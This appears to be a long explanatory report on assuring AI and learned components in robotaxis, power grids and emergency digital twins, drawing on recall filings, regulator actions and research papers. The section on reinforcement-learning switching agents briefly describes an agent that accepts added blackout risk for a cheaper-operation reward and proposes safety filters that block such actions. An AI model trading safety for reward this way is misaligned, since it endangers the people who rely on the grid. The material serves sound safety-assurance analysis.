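The European Commission tested two general-purpose precursors on data from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people driving. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead) separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. Time to collision (the time until two vehicles hit each other if neither changes speed) scored 0.832.

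The area under the curve is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1. A score of 0.883 is good, but it compares crashes and normal driving one to one, and crashes are extremely rare on the road. Under a common statistical model, an alarm with this score could flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, the alarm would flag 25,000 harmless stretches for each crash it catches.

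Such an indicator cannot pick out individual dangerous moments, but it can show that something has changed, for example if the share of flagged stretches rises from 20% to 25% after an update. It also reflects how people crash, often by following too closely. A robotaxi alone in a closed lane has no vehicle ahead of it, so it would look perfectly safe on both measures. A developer therefore also needs indicators for its own claims.

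### Waymo's freeway failures

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. At the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company therefore knew about the hazard before the first entry.

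Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 entries. The later ones come from a second recall, which Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times, cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars learn of closures |
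| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| 8 June | | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | | All the cars receive new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November |
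| 19 November | | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars, with no final repair yet |

According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. Press reports put the return in late July, starting in Phoenix on 29 July according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo may have first resumed freeway driving without passengers.

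In the April events, the cars did not recognise the signs that closed the ramp, which refuted a claim about recognition. Waymo responded with operational measures, and Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, reported that the suspension covered Phoenix. But a software weakness can also affect cars in other cities. Better information about planned closures also does not help a car that already detects cones and has to choose between them and another hazard.

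Four weeks later, cars in the Bay Area made the wrong choice, which refuted the planning claim. The filing attributes this to failed recognition, misplaced priorities or both. It does not list remote assistance as a cause, but remote staff may also have played some part. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said that the car sped up among construction trucks, and SFist (2026) reported that another of his videos showed a remote operator taking over before the trouble began.

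The repair addressed both causes Waymo had named. The new software recognises roadworks better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may already be inside a closure. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that has entered them. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo had only promised improvements. The amended version describes the changes but gives no figures for how well they worked.

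The incidents in October and November showed that the repair was not good enough. On 5 November three cars entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were holding traffic back while officers cleared debris, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Several officers had to block the car with their cruisers. This kind of closure moves along the road and has no cones, so a safety case that assumed fixed closures with signs and cones would not have covered it.

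Waymo has not published the cause of the new entries. It told regulators only that a car may enter and stay in a closed lane in unusual circumstances, so outsiders cannot tell whether the June repair failed to remove the old causes or whether a different weakness appeared.

The company said in May that its cars safely navigated more than 10,000 construction zones a day. At that rate, they would have passed 400,000 in the 40 days to 9 November, and 11 entries would be about one in 36,000, which is within the example safety case's limit of one in 30,000. But most of those zones are probably on city streets, where a mistake at low speed is less dangerous. If 2% of them were freeway closures, the rate would be about one in 730, or 40 times the limit. An indicator for a freeway claim therefore has to count only freeway closures.

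### What would have proved the repair

A quiet period after the return would have been weak evidence. Before the pause in May, the entries fell on three dates in about six months, or one date every two months. If the repair had achieved nothing, two months without an entry would still have had a probability of e^-1, or 37%. The entries in the November recall start in October, about two months after the late-July return, so a clean August and September could easily have misled people. Ruling out the old rate with 95% confidence would take about six clean months at the same level of freeway driving. (Counting all 13 entries separately would make the required period much shorter, but cars that make the same mistake on the same night are not independent.)

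Road workers would bear the risk during those six months, so most of the evidence has to come before the return. Combining several tests would have given stronger evidence.

1. Waymo could replay the 13 events in simulation with the old software and the new. The old software has to fail there too, because otherwise the simulation does not reproduce the fault. Passing these replays is a minimum, since engineers developed the repair with these events in mind.
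2. The new software would then face difficult closures that the engineers had not used, with different layouts, lighting, debris and traffic. With no entries in 300 of them, the rate on such closures is below 1% with 95% confidence. If only one closure in 300 is that difficult and the car never enters an easy one, the overall rate is below one in 30,000.
3. The developer also has to look for new faults. A car that gives cones more weight may hit debris that it would have avoided before, and a car that slows whenever it suspects roadworks may brake for no reason at 65 mph.
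4. Specialists behind the wheel could then drive the new version past real closures and count late recognitions and takeovers.
5. Finally, the cars would return without a driver in one region, under a stopping rule that Waymo had fixed beforehand.

The stopping rule matters because the second test depends on how well the chosen closures represent the difficult ones, and the Interstate 280 example shows how easily a developer can overlook a whole type. If a single entry had ended the freeway trial, up to ten of the eleven incidents in October and November would not have happened. Instead, cars were still driving on freeways three days after the police incident. A strict rule would cause some unnecessary pauses, but these would only make passengers' trips longer.

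To return to California freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports no numerical threshold. The DMV would review the evidence and could keep the restriction. Waymo extended the pause to its other cities and, as CBS News reported, continues freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. This is safer for workers, but, as with Tesla's supervised miles, Waymo would have to work out what the car would have done each time if the specialist had not taken over.

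### An update that created a fault

The school-bus failures began with a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars had a feature to stop them obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known trouble until the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

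The new prediction method may well have been better on average. The fault came from how it interacted with an older feature. Such faults are hard to find by testing either part alone, so a developer has to retest the whole car after an update, including in situations that seem unrelated to the change.

Monitoring worked fairly well at first. Waymo's own field data revealed an early case on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, then recalled 3,067 cars in December. It reported no collisions.

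But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo had made its updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the repair was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

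At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. In January 2026 a car stopped behind a school bus, then continued after a remote assistant wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. The software fix could not have prevented this. To protect children, the car has to stay stopped whatever might cause it to move, and proof that one cause has been removed does not show that it will.

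Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a citation requires an officer or a camera to record the violation, and schools close for the summer. A better indicator would be the share of all encounters with stopped school buses in which the car moved too early, measured from the cars' own video. Waymo also said the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Even if that is true, many drivers pass school buses illegally, so a car could do better than the average driver and still do something no careful driver would.

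### Floods, a power cut and emergency scenes

The car that drove into flood water in San Antonio in April had already detected the water, so the weakness was in its decision rather than its detection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 cars while it worked on a permanent repair.

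Restricting the operating domain is much faster than changing the software and requires no new claim about the learned components, but someone has to predict where flooding will occur. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas, which showed that the narrower restriction had not been enough.

In December 2025 a fire cut power in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. HeadTopics reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle had to wait 40 minutes. News Anyway reports that in July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks, immobilised Waymos blocked lanes and trapped shuttle buses.

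Both events concern the whole fleet. Stopping may be a safe fallback for one car, but 63 stopped cars can close a district. The developer therefore needs a separate claim that the fleet will not block roads in a crisis, with indicators such as how many minutes cars block lanes or how long requests for remote help go unanswered. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city and withstand surges in traffic. A company could partly test its ability to handle a surge by having hundreds of simulated cars ask its real control centre for help at once.

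On 8 July 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. It had found a pattern of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). It called this a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for a system that works as built but is not good enough. It also insisted that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", a phrase Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had used in 2025 for a car that drove around a stopped school bus.

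Whether a situation is rare depends on the size of the fleet. A private driver may never meet a situation that arises once in a million miles, but Waymo's fleet, which drives about four million miles a week, would meet it about four times a week. A developer that removes such events from its statistics as exceptions loses some of the most useful evidence about its safety case.

The problem continued after the letter. Waymo's other recall of 19 November followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

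### Cruise and honest reporting

Outsiders can judge whether a claim has failed only if the developer tells them what happened. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. Nusca cites the case as an example of how quickly one incident can derail a company.

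Although the initial collision may have been very hard to avoid, the car's own fallback caused the dragging. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a crash, but the car failed to recognise that a person was underneath it. The incident disproved a claim that the fallback was safe after a collision, regardless of the average crash rate.

Three weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information, including by not showing officials the dragging in its first account. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

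With the dragging left out, the evidence showed only a crash that another driver started, which a reviewer would reasonably put down to bad luck. Regulators cannot correct for such omissions with better statistics. They need to use sources that the company does not control, such as police reports, traffic cameras and road-authority records, and to require complete video from before the incident until the car has stopped for good.

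In Waymo's November case, by contrast, police and passengers recorded some of the failures, and the company's filings listed entries that had caused no harm. California could also respond more precisely, because rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it impose targeted restrictions, such as barring Waymo from freeways while its service continued on other streets.

### How a safe average can hide a dangerous road

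Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes is compatible with all these failures, partly because it leaves out freeways. Even if it included them, the entries into freeway roadworks would hardly have changed it, because none of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision. A car blocking an ambulance can also cause a death that doesn't appear in any crash statistic.

Even a figure that included freeways could hide a high crash rate on them. Suppose that a fleet drives 95% of its miles on city streets, where it has 5% as many serious crashes as human drivers would over the same miles, and 5% on freeways, where it has twice as many. Overall, the fleet would have 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

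Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence about the danger of the next one. They establish, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a collision is below about 24% per entry. The actual chance could be one in 1,000, as in the example safety case, or one in ten, and road workers would bear most of the added risk.

Waymo's critics and supporters can therefore both cite accurate figures. The crash record supports continuing the service on city streets, but the repeated entries support stopping it on freeways until the company has shown that its repair works. California was right to act on the entries without waiting for a death, because Waymo had driven far too few freeway miles to compare death rates.

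## Assuring learned components in power grids

Robotaxis entered closed lanes often enough for a regulator to count the entries and act. Large blackouts are much rarer, so a grid operator cannot wait for repeated failures to show that a new tool is unsafe. Long before AI, grid operators dealt with this problem by calculating in advance what would happen if part of the grid failed. A learned component is much easier to accept if operators can still use that calculation to catch its mistakes.

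### How a grid stays safe without AI

Generators turn in step with the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. If consumption exceeds production, they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus has the opposite effect, as Graber explains in *More control energy on account of the solar boom?* (2025). *Secondary control activation analysed and predicted with explainable AI* (Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut, 2021) warns that an operator who underestimates the reserves needed to correct an imbalance may have to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest (*load shedding*).

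Each line can also carry only a limited amount of power. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if it touches a tree it switches off automatically. Its power then moves to other lines and may overload those too. In August 2003, a cascade like this began in Ohio and blacked out about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local control room, so the operators did not know they were losing lines.

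The main defence against cascades is the *N-1 rule*, under which the grid must be able to lose any single line, transformer or generator without exceeding its limits. Suppose two identical lines connect a power station to a city and each can carry 100 MW. If each carries 60 MW, neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry 120 MW and may fail too. The operator can therefore send at most 100 MW over the pair. After a failure, the operator has to adjust the grid so that it could survive another.

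To apply the rule, software removes each element in turn from a model of the grid and solves the equations that determine how power divides among the remaining lines. The North American reliability body, NERC, requires transmission operators to assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes.

### Six uses, from forecasts to automatic control

| Use | What the component does | What can stop an error from doing harm |
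|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Predicts demand, wind and solar output | Reserves, if they are large enough |
| Outage screening | Picks the possible outages that need a full calculation | Nothing, if it skips a dangerous outage and that outage happens |
| Fast substitutes for power-flow optimisation | Estimates the cheapest safe output for each power station | A full power-flow calculation on the result |
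| Switching advice | Suggests reconnecting lines to relieve an overload | A simulation, then an operator's decision |
| Automatic balancing | Activates reserves | Other reserves, limits on the tool, an operator who steps in |
| Language-model assistants | Answers questions about alarms and sets up studies | An operator who notices the mistake |

Forecasting is the most established use of learned components in power grids. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers learned forecasts and tools that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. ISON's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), written for a network of system operators, still listed switching and fast outage analysis as possible research areas.

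How directly a component acts is only a rough guide to its danger. A screening tool does not operate switches, but when it wrongly skips an outage, nobody receives a warning, much as in Ohio in 2003. A substitute for power-flow optimisation can be harmless if the operator uses its answer only as the starting guess for a conventional solver. A bad guess then wastes some computing time, but the solver's result must still satisfy every limit before anyone uses it.

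### Ten missed dangers a day

Suppose a grid has 1,000 possible outages, of which 10 would currently overload a line. A learned screen detects 99% of dangerous outages, and the operator runs it every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. The expected number of misses is

10 × 0.01 × 96 = 9.6 per day

Most misses do no harm, because the outage also has to happen during those 15 minutes. If each line fails once a year on average, a missed outage would happen about once in ten years. The true rate may be higher, since lines fail more often in storms and heat waves, when operators also run the grid closer to its limits. Misses also cluster, as when a detector loses a pedestrian in frame after frame, so ten misses could be the same dangerous outage going undetected for two and a half hours.

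The usual remedy is to send uncertain cases to a full calculation, which helps only if the screen is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. If the screen predicts that an outage would load some line to 103% of its limit, the operator has to act on it anyway. If it predicts 92%, the software runs the full calculation. Suppose this adds 60 calculations to each check and catches nine out of ten of the outages that the screen used to miss. About one miss a day then remains, from outages where the screen's prediction is confident but wrong.

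In July 2026 a researcher at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, proposed a method that does not depend on this. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) uses the screen only to decide which calculations to skip, and checks those decisions against a random sample.

1. A simple linear formula gives every possible outage a score, based on the worst overload it predicts.
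2. The software picks a random sample of outages, without regard to their scores, and runs the full calculation on each.
3. From the sample, it finds the highest score below which it can state, with 90% confidence, that at most 15% of outages would overload a line.
4. It runs the full calculation on every outage above that score and skips the remaining ones.

The method repeats this for each new state of the grid. If conditions change and the formula gets worse, the sample contains more overloads, the threshold falls, and the software runs more full calculations. If the formula were useless, the software would check everything, which is slow but safe. A sample with no overloads must include at least 15 outages, the smallest n for which 0.85ⁿ ≤ 0.1.

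Manoharan tested the method on three public models, whose size engineers measure in *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

| Test grid | All outages that would overload a line | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Full calculations still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 63% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 300 buses | 4% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,354 buses | 34% | 0.3% | 23% or 47% (the paper gives both) |

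The audited method's advantage over ordinary screening appeared when conditions shifted. On the largest grid, a third of the outages that the linear formula classified as safe would have overloaded a line, and adding a 10% safety margin made no difference. The share was 67% with a threshold set on historical data and 1.1% with the audited method, which still required running 47% of the full calculations.

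In another test, on a heavily loaded version of the 300-bus grid, Manoharan replaced the usual way of sharing output among power stations with a program that minimised cost and ignored possible outages. The share of dangerous outages rose from 30% to 61%. A threshold set under the old conditions let through 16.6% of these, just over the limit. The audited method let through only 4.3%, but it ran 84% of the full calculations, which removed most of the saving in computation.

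These results support the method's robustness, but its guarantee is weak. In the example with 1,000 outages, only 1% are dangerous, so a screen could skip all the dangerous ones and still meet a limit of 15%. The same is true of the ordinary 300-bus test, where 4% were dangerous. A limit of 1% would require a clean sample of 230 outages, and on the two smaller grids the method could not certify this without checking every outage. A limit of 0.1% would require a clean sample of 2,302, more than the example grid has.

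Manoharan presents the method as a way to sort cases and accepts that it does not replace a full check where policy requires one. The method covers only overloaded lines, not voltage problems or outages that split the grid in two. The controller in the tests was an optimisation program, not a learned one.

There is often enough time to run the full check. One calculation on the 300-bus grid takes 12 milliseconds, so checking 1,000 outages would take 12 seconds, and an operator with 15 minutes would need no screening. Calculations take longer on larger grids, but the stronger reason for screening is that an automatic controller may compare hundreds of possible actions, each needing its own set of checks.

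### Proving what a neural network cannot do

Sampling leaves some chance of a dangerous exception. *Formal verification* aims to remove it by proving that no input in a stated range can make a network break a limit. The following toy network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons of the most common kind, which output zero unless their input is positive:

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

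Suppose safety requires that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to work out the range of each neuron separately. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron outputs at most 1. The second also outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it is too loose to prove that y stays within 1.5.

The simple method overlooks that the two neurons cannot both be active. An exact analysis goes through the cases:

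- If a is at least b, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If b is larger, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = b − a, which is again at most 1.

The true maximum is therefore 1, and the network is safe. A network can stay within a limit even when simple bounds fail to prove that it does.

Exact analysis becomes slow because each neuron can be on or off, so two neurons have four combinations and 100 have about 10³⁰. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the time can still grow steeply with the size of the network. A faster, less exact method replaces each neuron with a straight line that it never exceeds. For an input x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives an upper bound of (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1, which here is as good as the exact answer. In deeper networks, the gaps between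 lines and neurons accumulate from layer to layer, and the bound may become too loose to be useful.

In 2020, Venzke, Qu, Low and Chatzivasileiadis applied exact analysis to neural networks that replace power-flow optimisation, using grids of up to 300 buses. The worst constraint violations they proved possible were up to ten times larger than the worst found by ordinary testing. They occurred at the edges of the demand range used in training, and training the networks on a wider range than they would meet in use reduced the violations. Assessors therefore have strong reason not to rely on test samples alone. However, national grids can have thousands of buses, and later researchers have had to develop faster methods to analyse larger grids.

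A proof about a neural network's output does not show that the grid is safe unless it accounts for the grid's physics. Suppose someone proves that a neural network will never send more than 150 MW over the two lines to a city. With both lines working, each carries 75 MW, which is within its limit. If one fails, the other has to carry all 150 MW, which could overload it. The proof therefore has to include the equations for how power redistributes after each outage.

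Engineers often use a linear approximation of these equations, which exact solvers handle well, but a proof based on it inherits its errors. Using the true, nonlinear equations makes the proof much harder. A proof also holds only for the grid layouts and range of demand it covers, so it may no longer apply when the operator takes a line out for repair. Formal verification therefore seems most useful now for small neural networks with a narrow task, and for finding worst cases that developers can train on.

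### Filtering an agent that learns by trial and error

Switching suits reinforcement learning because there are so many possible moves. If ten lines and generators at a substation can each connect to either of two conductors, they have 512 distinct arrangements. Fifty such substations offer about 25,600 moves. Checking each move against 1,000 outages, at 12 milliseconds per outage, would take three and a half days on one processor. An agent that picks the 20 most promising moves would cut the checking time to four minutes.

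A developer could try to make the agent safe by penalising it for blackouts during training, but the agent may still accept some risk of a blackout in exchange for cheaper operation. If it gains one point for each hour of cheaper operation and loses 1,000 points for a blackout, it scores better by accepting any added risk below one in 1,000 per hour, which could mean eight or nine blackouts a year. A larger penalty makes blackouts rarer in training, which leaves the agent few examples to learn from.

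A safety filter, like those for cars, blocks unsafe actions. It simulates each switching move and discards any that would make the grid fail the N-1 check. It can also change a requested power station output to the nearest permitted value. If an agent requests 110 MW over the two lines to the city, a filter that checks only the present load would allow it, because each line would carry 55 MW. A filter that applies the N-1 rule would reduce it to 100 MW, which one line could carry if the other failed.

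The French grid operator RTE worked on an early version of this arrangement. In *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on years of RTE's records to imitate how dispatchers relieved overloaded lines. The tool was to test every action in a conventional simulator before proposing it to the dispatchers.

The filter can approve unsafe actions if its model of the grid is wrong. On a hot, still day, for example, a line may be able to carry only 85 MW when the filter assumes 100 MW. An action can also be safe now but leave no safe action an hour later, when demand has risen. To prevent this, the filter needs either a forecast, which will have its own errors, or proof that a recovery action will remain available, as in the Simplex designs for vehicles. It also needs a fallback for when it rejects every proposed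 action, such as a conventional program that reduces the output of certain power stations while an operator investigates.

### Swissgrid's Optimizer

A solver can check a proposed switching or dispatch action against the N-1 rule. Automatic balancing has no comparable check because the right amount of control energy depends on demand and sunshine in the coming minutes. Swissgrid's Optimizer, which has activated control energy automatically since 2025, is therefore harder to assure than one might expect from its simple task.

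The tool works in two steps. A learned model predicts the imbalance, and a conventional optimisation then chooses the cheapest mix of three kinds of reserve. The automatic reserve is the most expensive on average. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for its market partners, compares the tool with the human operators:

| Measure | Operators | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the imbalance forecast | 81 MW | 51 MW |
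| Projected annual cost | €256 million | €198 million |
| Counter-activations, in Swissgrid's units | 51 | 56 |

By November 2025 the tool performed 96% of activations. A *counter-activation* happens when a wrong forecast forces Swissgrid to buy energy in the opposite direction to correct its earlier purchase. Counter-activations rose by about a tenth because the tool commits more of the slower, cheaper reserves in advance. In its slides, Swissgrid calls this the "riskier, but economically optimal path", which the tool can take because its forecasts are better.

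That trade-off is reasonable on an ordinary day, but an average error of 51 MW is a poor guide to the worst days. The largest imbalance in the Swiss area was 1,400 MW in the first half of 2024 and 959 MW in the first half of 2025. For safety, it would be more useful to know the largest forecast errors and how close the automatic reserve came to running out.

The conditions in which the tool had learned changed on 1 January 2026. The companies that trade and supply electricity in Switzerland belong to *balance groups*, and until then each group's main incentive was to balance its own production and consumption. Under the new single price, Swissgrid rewards groups for helping to balance the whole country, so a group may deliberately produce a surplus when the country is short of electricity.

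Suppose the country is short by 100 MW and the Optimizer activates 100 MW. If a balance group sees the shortage and adds 60 MW of its own, the country has a 60 MW surplus, and the Optimizer has to reverse part of its purchase. Swissgrid published the imbalance about 15 minutes late, so groups might also respond to a shortage that had already passed. Its analysts advised the groups to change their positions in small steps to avoid oscillations.

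In its slides, Swissgrid expected "fundamental challenges" for the tool. The learned model needed two years of past data, none of which could show how groups would react to a price that did not yet exist. A model trained only on recent data would cope better with such reactions but worse at other times. Swissgrid proposed combining a long-term and a short-term model, with a third model setting the weight of each. It also planned alarms, dashboards, a weekly newsletter and joint training for operators. The agenda of Swissgrid's *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026* (2026), held in June, included an update on the tool.

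Identifying the change in advance and preparing for it is good assurance practice. But these slides and the project page lack much of what an outside assessor would want. They give no maximum amount that the tool may activate, no description of what happens if its data feed fails, and no safety case. Swissgrid may well have all of these internally. Its public accounts also differ on the operators' role. The project page describes fully automatic activation, whereas the *Annual Report 2025* describes a tool that makes recommendations. This matters because a safety case can count human judgement as a safeguard only if a person decides before the energy flows.

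A public safety case could probably rest mostly on the parts that do not learn. The automatic reserve responds to the measured imbalance, so it can correct a wrong forecast until it is exhausted. The central claim would be that the tool can never commit more energy in the wrong direction than the automatic reserve can cover. A hard cap on each activation, based on the reserve available at that moment, would support this claim whatever the model predicted. Operators would also need regular practice, since people who now make about one activation in 25 may find it hard to take over all of them in difficult conditions.

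### Language models and the trusted solver

Control-room staff can face hundreds of alarms at once, and language models can sort and explain them. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents aLLarMa, an application that answers plain-English questions about alarms and the state of the network. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model. The model can still misdescribe correct data when it writes an explanation, so EPRI's claim that this design eliminates hallucinations is too strong. A 2026 update also lets the tool suggest basic actions.

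*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter rule, under which an assistant may report a number only if a trusted solver or simulator produced it and the result passed an explicit check. The language model interprets the question, chooses the tools and explains the answer. The solver does the calculation, and a separate program checks the result against physical and operating limits. If the check fails, the assistant may retry a limited number of times, and must report failure if no result passes.

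The rule is meant to address the problem that a language model writes a wrong line loading as fluently as a right one, so an operator cannot tell them apart without repeating the calculation. In one of four case studies, on charging electric vehicles, Rojas and colleagues found that the model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet as the version that used a solver. In another, an assistant tried to repair 39 cases in which an outage would push the grid past its limits. It fixed 17 and cut total violations by 52%. The solver showed that the other 22 still had problems, but the assistant could not fix them even with the solver.

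An assistant can set up a study with the wrong inputs and still return a result that passes every check. For example, if an operator asks whether a line can go out of service tonight and the assistant uses last night's demand, the solver's result will be accurate for those inputs but unreliable for tonight. The assistant should therefore show the operator which grid model, time and outages it used. Raphson, EPRI's assistant for planning studies, has the engineer approve the scope of work first, which gives the engineer a chance to catch such a mistake. Control-room operators may have less time for that.

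### What grid and nuclear regulators expect

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations treats these tools as support for human operators and discusses problems such as poor data, cyberattacks and misplaced trust. The paper is only guidance, but NERC's mandatory standards require the operator to assess the grid and keep it within its limits, whatever software produced the assessment. Relying on the operator works well for screening and switching advice, where the operator can run a full calculation afterwards. It works less well for automatic balancing, where someone who checks the results only occasionally has little chance to prevent a single bad decision. European law adds separate duties for AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

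Nuclear regulators have the longest experience with safety cases, and their main question about a new component is what happens when it fails. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published a joint paper on AI. They recognise that an AI component's probability of failure is very hard to quantify, and they advise developers to consider the consequences of a failure together with how much autonomy the system has. An AI tool that helps inspectors look for cracks in photographs would therefore need much less evidence than one that could move a control rod.

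Britain already sets demanding requirements for conventional software in reactor protection. The operator has to show that the developers worked to a high standard and, separately, that independent examination of the finished product supports confidence in it. A neural network weakens the first argument because nobody can trace its weights to requirements. The second argument then has to rely more on testing, which can support only modest claims.

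The main protection system at the Sizewell B power station, which opened in 1995, runs on software. Assessors found it difficult to justify a claim that the system would fail only once in 10,000 demands. They could accept one failure in 1,000 because a second, simpler system that does not use software can also shut down the reactor. Testing can support the weaker claim, since 3,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough for 95% confidence, while the stricter claim would need 30,000.

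A grid operator could use the same reasoning for a learned balancing tool. It would make only modest claims about the model's reliability and put most of its effort into showing that the reserves, caps and human operators can keep the grid stable when the model is wrong. The reserves would have to cover the model's worst errors as well as the loss of a power station, and both at once if a heat wave could cause them together.

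## Assuring digital twins used in emergencies

Grid operators can hold reserves to cover their worst forecast errors, but emergency planners have no equivalent if their digital twin fails to predict a flood, and they may discover the error only when water enters houses.

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition of a digital twin from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. By this definition, data from the real system keep updating the twin, and the twin's predictions inform decisions that affect the real system. A flood map that a city prints once a decade does not meet this definition. In an emergency, people usually carry out the decisions, for example by closing a road or ordering an evacuation.

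### How each part of a flood twin fails

| Part | What it does | How it can fail in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Report river levels and rainfall | The flood carries away a gauge, or cuts power to the mast that relays its readings |
| Physical model | Calculates where the water will go | Debris blocks a bridge or a levee breaks, so the model's terrain is wrong |
| Surrogate model | Approximates the physical model in seconds | The flood is larger than any simulation in the training data |
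| Damage and dependency model | Predicts which equipment fails, and what fails as a result | A dry pumping station turns out to depend on a flooded substation |
| Advice to planners | Turns the predictions into a map or a recommendation | It arrives after the escape road has flooded, or hides how uncertain it is |

On 14 July 2021 the river Ahr destroyed the gauge at Altenahr in western Germany, after a last reading of about 5.7 metres. Hydrologists later estimated that the river had peaked at around 10 metres, and more than 130 people died in the valley. A digital twin that kept using the last reading would have shown a river that had stopped rising. When a gauge stops reporting, the twin should widen its range of predictions and treat the loss of data as a warning, because a gauge that fails in the hour when the river passes its record has probably been damaged by the flood.

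Instruments can also give wrong readings while still transmitting. After the earthquake off Japan in March 2011, the country's meteorological agency first estimated a magnitude of 7.9, far below the true 9.0. Its first warning predicted waves of 3 metres in Iwate, where they exceeded 10 metres in places. The agency began raising its forecasts about half an hour later, but power cuts stopped some people from receiving the updates.

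Shen and Zhou (2025), in *Hazard-Responsive Digital Twin for Climate-Driven Urban Resilience and Equity*, point out that most twins assume stable connections and complete data. Their twin gives each data source a weight based on its past accuracy and shifts weight to drones and satellites when ground sensors fail. In a simulated wildfire, power cut and heatwave, its indoor temperature predictions stayed stable after it lost some sensors. This is weak evidence that the predictions would be accurate in a real city, because the district was invented. A twin cut off from its sensors can also give stable predictions because nothing corrects them.

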